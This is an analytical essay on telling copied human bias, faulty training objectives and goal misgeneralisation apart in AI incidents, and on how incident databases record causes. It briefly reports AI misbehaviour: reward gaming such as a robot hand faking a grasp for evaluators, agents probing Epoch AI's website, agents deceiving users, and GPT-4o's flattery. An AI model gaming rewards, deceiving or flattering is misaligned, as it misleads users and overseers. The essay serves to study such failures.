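# Telling copied human bias from faulty objectives in AI incidents

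## The competing diagnoses and how they overlap

An AI incident is a documented event that implicates an AI system in actual or near harm. Investigators tend to explain such events in one of three ways. The system may have accurately copied human behaviour, including bad habits. It may have pursued an objective that its developers chose badly. Or it may have learned, from sound training, a rule that failed in situations the training did not cover. These explanations call for different repairs and sometimes place the fault with different people, but more than one can often fit the same event.

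An imaginary software company receives more job applications than its staff can read, so it installs a program that scores résumés and shortlists the highest scorers. After some months, a manager notices that the program shortlists men more often than women with the same experience.

A manager whose hiring program favours men could see the same shortlist in each of three cases. The developers may have trained the program on the past decisions of the company's recruiters, who favoured men, and it learned to do the same. Or the recruiters may have been fairly even-handed, but the developers trained the program to predict something they mistook for merit, such as years of unbroken employment, which gives a low score to anyone who took leave to raise children. Or the developers may have chosen a good measure, the result of a supervised coding test, and the program predicted it well for past applicants.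 Most of those applicants came from two universities where strong programmers happened to list a certain contest on their résumés. Applicants from elsewhere, who were more often women, had the skill but hadn't listed the contest, so the program marked them down.

### Three diagnoses

All the other terms depend on two. The *intended behaviour* is what the people responsible for a system wanted it to do, judged by a stated standard. The *training target* is what the developers trained the system to match or maximise.

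*Faithful imitation* means reproducing a pattern of human behaviour, including its harmful parts, at about the same rate as people do. The best-known early demonstration is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). It used a standard program that reads web text and gives each word a position in an abstract space, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. The study then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people pair names or objects with pleasant and unpleasant words, by using distance between words in place of reaction time. The results matched those from people, although nobody had programmed the associations in. Flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did, and European-American names lay closer to them than African-American names did. The experiment is better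 evidence that the program's biases run in the same direction as people's than that they occur at about the same rate, because word distances and reaction times have no common unit for comparing rates.

*Specification failure* is harm that results when a system pursues a training target, other than copying people, that differs from the intended behaviour. Using unbroken employment as a stand-in for merit is one example. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example from robotics. The designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. The fault was in the reward formula, since the system had no human example of this behaviour to copy and the learning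 method worked as designed.

*Misgeneralisation* means behaviour that fits the training target in training but departs from it in new situations. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play a simple platform game called CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

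The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents did far better at pursuing it.

Langosco and colleagues gave a formal test to separate this kind of failure from plain incompetence. It compares p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ through a level if the agent is pursuing some reward or other, with p_dev(τ), the probability of that path if the agent is a device following a rule that serves no goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but its behaviour still looks goal-directed, meaning that p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond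 reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little extra training would bring the ability out. They do not require the system to contain a goal in any deeper sense, so the idea can apply to a program that scores résumés.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that doesn't seek coins will still run into many of them on its way to the right. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

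It is less clear how often misgeneralisation causes problems outside such games. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by governments, found little evidence that it was a major cause of misbehaviour in general-purpose systems at the time, but said it might help explain why users can manipulate them.

Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed a rough forerunner of this three-way division in 1996. According to the entry on algorithmic bias in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they divided bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which has roots in social institutions; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in use. Preexisting bias corresponds fairly well to what a system would imitate. The other two categories match only loosely, since a badly chosen objective is a decision rather than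 a technical constraint.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Some arithmetic helps to keep the diagnoses apart. Choose one measure of group difference, here the percentage of men shortlisted minus the percentage of women, and work it out four times for the same pool of applicants:

- M is the gap in the decisions of the deployed model.
- T is the gap that would result if the model hit its training target perfectly.
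- H is the gap when people make the decisions. Measuring it gives the *human baseline*.
- I is the gap under the intended behaviour.

Then

M − I = (M − T) + (T − H) + (H − I)

T and H each appear once with a plus and once with a minus on the right-hand side, so they cancel and the equation holds for any values. The left-hand side is the total departure from what the company wanted. The right-hand side divides it into the model's departure from its target, the target's departure from human behaviour, and human behaviour's departure from what the company wanted.

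The following numbers are invented and are in percentage points, with one row for each version of the hiring tool. We assume the company wants no gap.

| Diagnosis | M | T | H | I | M − T | T − H | H − I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful imitation (trained on recruiters' decisions) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Specification failure (trained on unbroken employment) | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
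| Misgeneralisation (trained on the coding test) | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 | −1 | 2 |

The manager sees only the first column, which is 12 in every row. Anyone choosing between the rows has to find T and H, which means getting the training target from the developers and having human recruiters assess the same applicants.

A large M − T among new applicants, as in the last row, counts as misgeneralisation only if the difference was small among the applicants in the training data. If it was large there too, the model never learned its target properly. For example, a model trained on recruiters' decisions with a gap of 12 might show a gap of 18 on the same applicants. This is *bias amplification*, where the group difference is larger in the model's decisions than in its training data.

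Economists and lawyers have used a similar device. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, treat discrimination by algorithm as a problem of attribution: given a gap, which part of the process produced it? In an appendix they write D(v) for the difference between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in the average of any quantity v. Let f be applicants' true productivity and g the outcome the designer measures in its place. Let h∘r be the best score that the available inputs allow, and t∘r the score the trained program actually gives. Then

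D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The first term is the real difference in productivity between the groups, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage. The bracketed terms are the bias from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. If the intended behaviour is to score people by their true productivity, then I equals D(f) and the two schemes fit together. The terms for inputs and training add up to M − T, and the term for the choice of outcome equals T − I. The identity above splits T − I into the gap between T and human behaviour and the gap between human behaviour and I. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't need this split to ask whether the algorithm discriminated, but it is needed to ask whether the algorithm got its discrimination from people.

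Both equations are only arithmetic, so neither proves a cause. Suppose M, T and H all equal 12, but the developers trained the program on sales figures and never showed it a recruiter's decision. These values fit the top row of the table perfectly, yet the program copied nobody in the company. Customers may have shared the recruiters' prejudices. The parts can also offset one another. If M is 12, T is 0 and H is 12, the identity reads 12 = 12 − 12 + 12, and the model's gap matches the human gap exactly although its target contained no gap. An auditor who compared only the model with the recruiters would conclude that it had imitated them, and might be wrong. Showing imitation requires evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the human behaviour, for instance that a program retrained on the decisions of fairer recruiters produces a smaller gap.

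### Biased by what standard

When people are called "biased", the word refers to H − I. This difference can't be calculated from the training data alone, because a file of recruiters' decisions contains H but not I.

The word-association experiment recovered very different kinds of associations. Narayanan, one of the researchers, sorts them in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Some are prejudices that society rejects. Some, such as a preference for flowers over insects, are harmless. Others are facts about the world. For example, the researchers could accurately predict the share of women among American workers in each of 50 occupations from how close the occupation's word was to feminine words. The researchers use "bias" for all of these in a morally neutral sense, and Narayanan adds that algorithms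 have no good way of telling them apart. All of them are regularities in text, and people judge which ones are prejudices.

In hiring, the size of the bias depends on the standard chosen. Suppose, for the recruiters with a gap of 12 points, that unequal access to training has left the men in the pool somewhat better prepared, so that a perfectly accurate test of present skill would produce a gap of 4 points (the numbers are again invented). If the company wants to select strictly on present skill, I = 4 and its recruiters are biased by 8 points. If it wants to offset the unequal access, I = 0 and the same recruiters are biased by 12 points. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a choice between two algorithms, one of which selects workers who are 1% more productive but cuts the number of minority hires by 10%. Data can measure this trade-off, but whether the gain justifies the loss is, as they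 say, a value judgment.

A company might want its system to reproduce its recruiters' habits. Judged by the company's wishes, I equals H, M − I is zero, and nothing went wrong. The women it rejected would disagree, and a court might too. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designers are malicious or indifferent. The definition of intended behaviour therefore includes a stated standard. An investigator may measure a system against its developers' wishes, the law or a principle of fairness, and the answers can differ, so a diagnosis that doesn't state its standard is incomplete.

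### Language models and their several targets

A scoring program usually has one training target, but the language models behind chatbots have several, one after another. Developers first train a *base model*, which learns only to predict what comes next in passages from a vast collection of mostly human writing. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example answers, ratings or automatic checks. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques applied after the initial training. Developers often use ratings to train a *reward model*. People pick the better of two answers, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and its scores then serve as the reward for the assistant. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank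 CSIS, connects the two stages to different faults. Imitating human text exposes a model to cheating, bias and overconfidence, among other human behaviour, while feedback in post-training can teach it to optimise for the wrong things.

A reward model imitates human judgments rather than human behavior, so an assistant trained to score highly on it need not act as any person would. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object while human evaluators watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping. The reward model may have captured the evaluators' ratings quite accurately, but this was still a specification failure because the hand was rewarded for approval and the designers wanted a grasp.

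For a chatbot, the T in the identity needs a label for its stage, and the H needs a label for the group it refers to: the people who wrote the web text, the raters, or professionals doing the job the chatbot now does.

### When copying people is the wrong objective

The first row of the table shows the main difficulty with the three diagnoses. The developers told the program to predict whom the recruiters would shortlist, and it copied their choices without error. But the company wanted good engineers, not a copy of its recruiters' taste, so the objective was also wrong. Because T equals H, T − I and H − I are the same 12 points, and no measurement can separate them. Copied bias and a faulty objective are therefore two descriptions of the same problem here.

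Many writers on AI safety would call it misspecification, a term they use broadly for any gap between what designers want and what they build into training. Rudner and Toner distinguish an ideal specification (what the designer wants), a design specification (the stand-in the designer uses) and a revealed specification (what the system does). These correspond closely to I, T and M. Their scheme has no separate category for human behaviour, so they present Amazon's résumé tool, which was trained on the company's past hires and rated women lower, as a case of misspecification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise includes flawed training data, as well as flawed rewards, under specification gaming.

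*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines misspecification most broadly. The term covers biases and factual errors in web text (misspecified data), a poor choice of learning algorithm (a misspecified training process), and a failure to say what the system should do in unfamiliar situations. All three diagnoses therefore count as misspecification. This suits the paper's purpose, which was to list the mistakes a designer can make, but it means that calling an incident misspecification doesn't identify which mistake was made.

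From here on, specification failure has the narrow sense defined above, which excludes targets that consist in copying people. One reason to prefer this sense is that faithful imitation behaves differently as models improve. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, distinguishes two kinds of false answer. Some occur because the model has not learned its training data well enough, such as wrong multiplications by the base model GPT-3. Others, which the paper calls imitative falsehoods, are likely continuations of the human text the model learned from. Better learning should reduce the first kind and, the paper argues, *increase* the second. *Truthful AI* (2021) likewise concludes that GPT-3 probably repeats misconceptions precisely because it is good at its training objective, and that making it larger will not fix this. Both arguments concern models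 trained only to predict text, since post-training changes the target, but for those models they give a prediction that an investigator can check.

The other reason is the comparison with people. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that trains an algorithm on its managers' past hiring, finds that it selects mostly men, and considers scrapping it and going back to the managers. If the algorithm faithfully imitated the managers, going back to them restores the source of the bias. In the case where the algorithm's target was unbroken employment and the recruiters' own gap was 2 points, going back to the recruiters would remove most of the harm, yet the broad usage gives both cases the same name.

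The narrow usage can make "it only copied people" sound like an excuse, even though somebody decided that copying people was good enough. Kleinberg and colleagues say the weak point of every algorithm is the choices its builders make, and using human decisions as the target is one of those choices. Finding that a system faithfully imitated people establishes where a pattern came from, but not who should have stopped it.

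Specification failure and misgeneralisation can also be hard to separate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the specification as incorrect in the first case and incomplete in the second. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By that standard, the designers of the coin game underspecified their task when they left every coin at the right-hand end, and placing coins randomly in 2% of levels corrected the specification. Shah and colleagues count a system's feedback as correct if it rewarded the right behaviour in the situations that came up, so on their view the game was specified properly. The definitions used here follow theirs. Even so, an assistant trained on a reward model that generalises poorly is trained towards a bad target, so the reward model's misgeneralisation becomes the assistant's specification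 failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out that a system can have an imperfect objective and then generalise badly from it.

Copying can itself be a form of misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it shared its world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. Its developers had never made imitation the objective. A hiring program could fail in the same way if its files contained recruiters' comments alongside coding-test results. If the comments predicted the scores well in training, the program might come to rely on them, and keep relying on them for new applicants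 against whom the recruiters were prejudiced. The program would then be both imitating the recruiters and misgeneralising from the test, so an investigator who reported only one of these would give an incomplete account.

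## What incident databases record about causes

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company's hiring program shortlists men more often than equally experienced women, and an editor adds the story to a public database of AI incidents. A researcher who later uses the database to find out what share of incidents came from copying people would need to know the program's training target and how often the company's recruiters shortlisted comparable men and women. News reports often leave out how developers trained a program, and journalists have little reason to measure the recruiters' choices.

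No existing database can show what share of AI incidents come from copied human bias rather than faulty objectives. Researchers have coded the causes of cases in the AI Incident Database in at least three ways, but none of their schemes has a field for whether a system behaved as people do. The codes are more useful for estimating how many incidents the distinction applies to.

### How a case gets into the database

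The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. They accept alleged harms as well as proven ones, and file reports of the same event under one number.

Entries in an incident database can represent very different amounts of harm. Some cover a single car crash. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Even a perfect count of incidents by cause would therefore not show each cause's share of the harm.

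Editors of the AI Incident Database work mainly from news articles, legal allegations and other public documents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of gap in these sources. Some facts exist but the editors can't get them, such as the configuration of a company's model. Others are unrecoverable, for instance because logs were poor or destroyed. The paper adds that causation itself may be unknowable, since calling a system the cause of a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it. That seems too pessimistic for a hiring program, because someone with access to it, which the editors lack, could retrain it on different data and run the same résumés again.

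Cases also enter the database before anyone has worked out what happened. In one entry from November 2026, an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, and the city said in its notice that the cause was unknown. In another, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during another firm's safety test. Epoch did not name the models in its report because it had not verified which ones were involved.

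Any clue to the cause may appear only in an entry's free text. In the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* listing, the entry for Amazon's experimental hiring tool mentions that the company reportedly trained it on a decade of résumés, largely from men. This hints at imitation, but it doesn't show whether the program learned to predict recruiters' choices or how those recruiters treated the women who applied.

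### Inferring technical causes from news reports

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (2023), set out a way to infer technical causes from public reports. Their scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, works from what outsiders can see towards what they can't:

1. The annotator labels the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal.
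2. The annotator looks up other incidents involving systems with the same goal and notes which technologies those systems used.
3. From these precedents, the reports and expert knowledge, the annotator infers which technology this system probably used.
4. The annotator repeats the search with the technology added, and infers the likely technical causes of the failure.

Each label comes with a passage from the reports, a comment explaining the choice and a confidence rating. "Known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does.

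Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". They find two similar incidents involving the same goal, translation. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and in the other, a Chinese app produced a racial slur. They use these incidents to help identify two causes of the mistranslation, Distributional Bias and Limited Training Data.

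This is a sensible procedure for people who can't inspect the system, but it makes the answer depend on resemblance between incidents. A translation program that pairs "he" with "hardworking" may well be repeating an association in the human text it learned from. When a program turns a greeting into a threat, it is harder to see whom it would be copying, and one of the reports in the example points to a different difficulty, the large number of Arabic dialects. Using the first case to interpret the second could lead someone to assign it the wrong cause.

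In the first batch, researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident, and marked 51% of their labels as only "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because the 51% appears to cover goals and technologies as well. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 49 were goals. If the annotators were sure of every goal, about 61% of the technology and cause labels were only potential.

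An incident can reasonably have several causes listed, since the diagnoses can overlap. But the labels form a flat list, so a reader can't tell which cause mattered most. Some labels don't explain the behaviour at all. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page currently lists 42 incidents with Lack of Transparency as a known technical failure. That may explain why nobody caught or repaired a fault, but not why the fault arose.

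Two labels on that page look relevant to the three diagnoses. Annotators have marked Generalization Failure as known in 68 incidents and potential in 24, and Distributional Bias as known in 39 and potential in 25. They were less sure about bias, since 39% of its labels are only potential, compared with 26% for generalisation.

Misgeneralisation requires a system to have behaved properly in training, so the label Generalization Failure is not enough to diagnose it, despite the similar name. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal in the taxonomy, with 37 incidents, and an account of a crash seldom shows how the car's software performed on its training data. The same news story could result from a car that never learned to recognise a certain obstacle or from one that recognised it only in familiar surroundings.

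The label Distributional Bias is even harder to interpret, because an annotator could reasonably apply it to all three versions of the hiring program. The recruiters' decisions and the employment records both favoured men, and the coding-test data poorly represented applicants from most universities. The label therefore fits faithful imitation, specification failure and misgeneralisation equally well.

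Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, raise a similar problem with a South Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. AIID annotators attributed the remarks to distributional bias. Ezell and colleagues say that with more information, investigators could identify causes more precisely, for example by checking whether the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback used in training. The chatbot was imitating people if it picked up the remarks from their conversations, but the training target was at fault if the instructions led raters to reward such remarks.

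Any taxonomy of technical failures is hard to apply to harms that involve no technical failing. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AIID includes such harms, for example deliberate deepfakes, and that GMF doesn't suit them. Faithful imitation can be another case. When a program has learned its recruiters' preferences without error, an annotator has to call the data itself a technical failure or leave the cause blank.

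### Sorting harms by mechanism

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 AIID incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three involve intentional harm: the developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker interferes with it. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where it is used.

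AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. Because the incidents were randomly sampled, the estimated share in the whole database is roughly 38% to 51%. The definition of AI failure includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Hoffmann's examples include COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and an Arkansas program that miscalculated hours of home care for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy. A system that copied human prejudice perfectly would also count as an AI failure, because its output is biased.

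Hoffmann takes the 89 cases as a sign that organisations keep using AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably. That is plausible for miscalculated care hours and for crashes, but it doesn't follow for every case of bias, because a program that copies recruiters' biased decisions may be doing its job very reliably.

The same program might instead count as integration harm, because it functions as its developers intended. Specification failures can also fall into this category. Hoffmann's examples include a Starbucks scheduling program that allocated shifts to match predicted customer traffic, putting the company's savings ahead of its staff's need for regular hours. The program's target was badly chosen if the intended behaviour includes predictable hours, but by the company's own standard nothing went wrong if Starbucks wanted only to save money.

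In another of Hoffmann's examples, Amazon's product search ranked misleading products about vaccines above accurate ones, which Hoffmann describes as a side effect of algorithms meant to promote popular and relevant products. To the extent that the rankings reflected what customers bought and clicked on, the algorithms were reproducing customers' preferences, which makes this partly a case of imitation. CSET's mechanisms therefore do not correspond one-to-one with the diagnoses. All three diagnoses can fall under AI failure, and imitation can also fall under integration harm.

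The scheme is still reasonable for Hoffmann's purpose, which was to identify who should act to prevent a harm. A developer who sets out to cause harm calls for a different response from a user who misuses an ordinary tool. But in 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had designed a harmful system or misused an existing one, because outsiders generally can't identify the underlying model. Finding out what the developers trained that model to do is harder than identifying it.

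### Entity, intent and timing

The third set of codes comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents:

| Field | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity (main cause) | AI 699; human 281; other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958; before deployment 22; other 8 |
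| Risk domain (five most common) | Malicious actors and misuse 283; AI system safety, failures and limitations 261; discrimination and toxicity 219; misinformation 109; privacy and security 76 |

The entity field looks closest to a causal diagnosis. In 71% of incidents it is coded "AI", which means only that the harm arose from the system's decisions or actions, not that machines rather than people were responsible. "Human" covers improper use, malicious design and the choice of poor training data. A hiring program that learned from prejudiced recruiters fits both codes, because the program made the decisions and a person chose the data. Neither code records whether the program's decisions resembled those of any person.

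The timing field is even less informative here, because 97% of the incidents have the same code. All three versions of the hiring program originate in training and harm applicants after deployment. MIT's coders record when the risk occurs, so they would probably give all three that same code.

Among the finer risk categories, only subdomain 7.1 refers directly to specification failure and misgeneralisation, and it groups the two together. It covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals. Its definition lists reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, and goal misgeneralisation as two ways this can happen. Very few incidents have this code. Of the 261 incidents in the safety and failures domain, 253 belong to another subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. If each incident has only one subdomain within its domain, at most 8 remain for 7.1 and the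 three other subdomains.

Misgeneralisation and reward hacking may be more common than that small number suggests. A robot that misgeneralises looks much like one that lacks capability, and coders who see only a news report have little basis for choosing the more specific explanation. The 988 coded incidents also cover only a little over half of the incident numbers the AIID had issued by mid-November 2026, so many recent incidents involving AI agents may be missing.

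MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to apply these codes because human review is too slow for the volume of reports. A pilot study, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), tested whether the models could match experts. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently classified 10 incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

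The two reviewers often disagreed at first. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The models did best on the causal codes. All eight matched the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other, by a clear margin, but this comparison is based on only 30 ratings (three causal codes for each of 10 incidents).

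This kind of agreement shows that readers interpret the reports consistently. The reviewers had to ignore anything they knew about the incidents beyond the reports. If a reporter mistakenly blamed a hiring program's bias on its programmers, both reviewers and all eight models could agree on the wrong cause. A better model wouldn't solve this, because the article doesn't contain the facts needed to correct the mistake.

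An annotator who knew only that the hiring program favoured men would probably give all three versions the same codes: Distributional Bias in GMF, AI failure in CSET's scheme, and an unintentional, post-deployment harm caused by AI in MIT's. An annotator who also knew how the developers had trained each version could label the coding-test version a Generalization Failure in GMF. Even then, no code would distinguish the version that copied the recruiters from the one that rewarded unbroken employment.

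### Which incidents anyone hears about

Many incidents should be excluded when calculating the share caused by copied human bias or by faulty objectives. When a criminal clones a woman's voice to extort money from her parents, the software does what its user asked, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two was the cause. MIT's coders classified 416 of the 988 incidents (42%) as intentional. That leaves at most about 570 to diagnose, and probably fewer, since some unintentional harms come from human error in using a system.

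The AIID's recent additions show a similar mix of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten themes. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and sexual imagery and abuse for 12. Together, these mostly deliberate harms make up 43% of the total. Only 5 incidents fall under the theme that includes employment, pricing and profiling, where a case like the hiring program would probably go.

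These proportions partly reflect the editors' own research. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, then searched back through local news for earlier cases. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents in the batch concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. The same caution applies to growth over time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, but the larger batch in 2026 included older events that nobody had yet entered.

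Journalists select incidents before the databases do. Hoffmann expects the AIID to contain too many incidents that grab attention or relate to current debates, and too few of the less spectacular kinds, such as integration harm. Paeth and colleagues point to harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual can observe them.

Faithfully copied human bias seems especially easy to miss. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater makes the news because a human driver would seldom do it. If a hiring program rejects women at the same rate as the recruiters did, the company's results don't change when it switches to the program, and each rejected applicant sees only one decision. But prominent public debate about racial and gender bias in AI encourages journalists to look for it. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so nobody can correct the database's figures by assuming that it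 undercounts imitation.

Other monitors collect cases differently but have the same gap. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents and hazards from news articles around the world. In September 2026 it held about 17,629 entries, nearly ten times as many as the AIID, although hazards include events that have not yet harmed anyone. The monitor adds an AI-generated explanation of why an event counts as an incident or a hazard. In the OECD entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), that explanation depends on whether harm has occurred rather than on why the system behaved as it did.

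That entry concerns figures from the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for AI systems that deceive users, ignore instructions or escape their control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs the Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), the Observatory relies on users' posts on the social network X and logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

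The Observatory focuses on strange behaviour by AI agents, so it is a better place than the AIID to look for specification failure and misgeneralisation. But its categories describe what the agents did rather than the causes. An agent might lie because it learned from text in which people lie, because its training rewarded answers that pleased users, or because honest habits from training failed to carry over to a new task. The monthly count also depends on how many people use agents and how many of them post about misbehaviour, so a rise in cases need not mean that each agent misbehaves more often.

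AI companies can see far more than the editors of public databases. According to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour in September 2026. The companies also have the logs and training records for their own models, which the editors lack.

### What an investigator would need

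Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank account. They borrow from fields like aviation, where accident investigators look for a chain of causes. *System factors* arise in development and include training data, human feedback and learning methods. *Contextual factors* arise in use, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in the agent's performance, such as overlooking a warning, and the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

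Their detailed list of system factors matches the three diagnoses more closely than any of the AIID's codes do. It has an entry for feedback that specifies an undesirable proxy goal, which corresponds to specification failure, and one for failure to learn the intended goal robustly, which corresponds to misgeneralisation. Faithful imitation has no entry of its own. The entry for false or misleading training data covers part of it, but an accurate record of recruiters' decisions can also teach a program to discriminate.

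Ezell and colleagues also list the information investigators need to test such explanations, which public databases usually lack. The table below covers the items most relevant to the diagnoses and adds a final row for a measurement that is not on their list.

| Information | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Logs of prompts, tool results and outputs | Whether a user's request, an attack or a broken tool explains the behaviour |
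| The model's written reasoning | Whether it described a plan to exploit its objective, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Records of training data, feedback and learning methods | What the training target was, and whether it consisted in copying people |
| Change logs | Which update came before the behaviour |
| Access to the same version of the system, with the same settings | How it behaves on familiar and unfamiliar cases |
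| Human decisions on comparable cases | Whether people show the same pattern, and at what rate |

Activity logs are the natural starting point because they can show that none of the three diagnoses fits an incident. But they don't distinguish the three versions of the hiring program, because each log would contain a résumé as input and a low score as output.

Training records separate them. They would show whether the developers used recruiters' decisions, employment histories or coding tests, and so they supply T, the gap in the target itself. Rerunning the program on old and new applicants would then distinguish misgeneralisation from a failure to learn the target at all. An investigator needs the original version of the program for this, since a company may have changed it after the complaint.

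Even a developer with complete access to a model and its training records may not find a clear cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination.

The evidence may also have been deleted or never stored. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored no such data by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, and keep them longer for high-risk uses or when an incident needs investigation. They recognise that this reduces privacy, and propose giving the public redacted reports while letting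 investigators request the full records.

Their list omits human decisions because it is designed to find out what went wrong in an agent, and people's performance on the same task is not part of the agent. But to show that an agent faithfully imitated people, an investigator needs a comparison with their decisions as much as the training records. The company with the hiring program may already have the data for this if it kept the applications its recruiters handled before the program arrived, including the ones they rejected.

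## Systems trained on human decisions and systems trained on proxies

A program that scores people usually learns from past cases. For each case, the developers supply inputs, such as a résumé, and a *label*, the recorded answer that the program learns to predict. If the label is a recruiter's decision, a program that learns well will decide as the recruiter did. If the label is a later event, such as an arrest or a medical bill, the program learns to predict that event. So the first thing to find out about a scoring program is what its label records.

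Labels seldom record exactly what developers care about. A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in training as a substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. A bad proxy is easy to miss because developers tend to test a program against the same label they trained it on, and the program may do very well on that test.

### A program built to match its selectors

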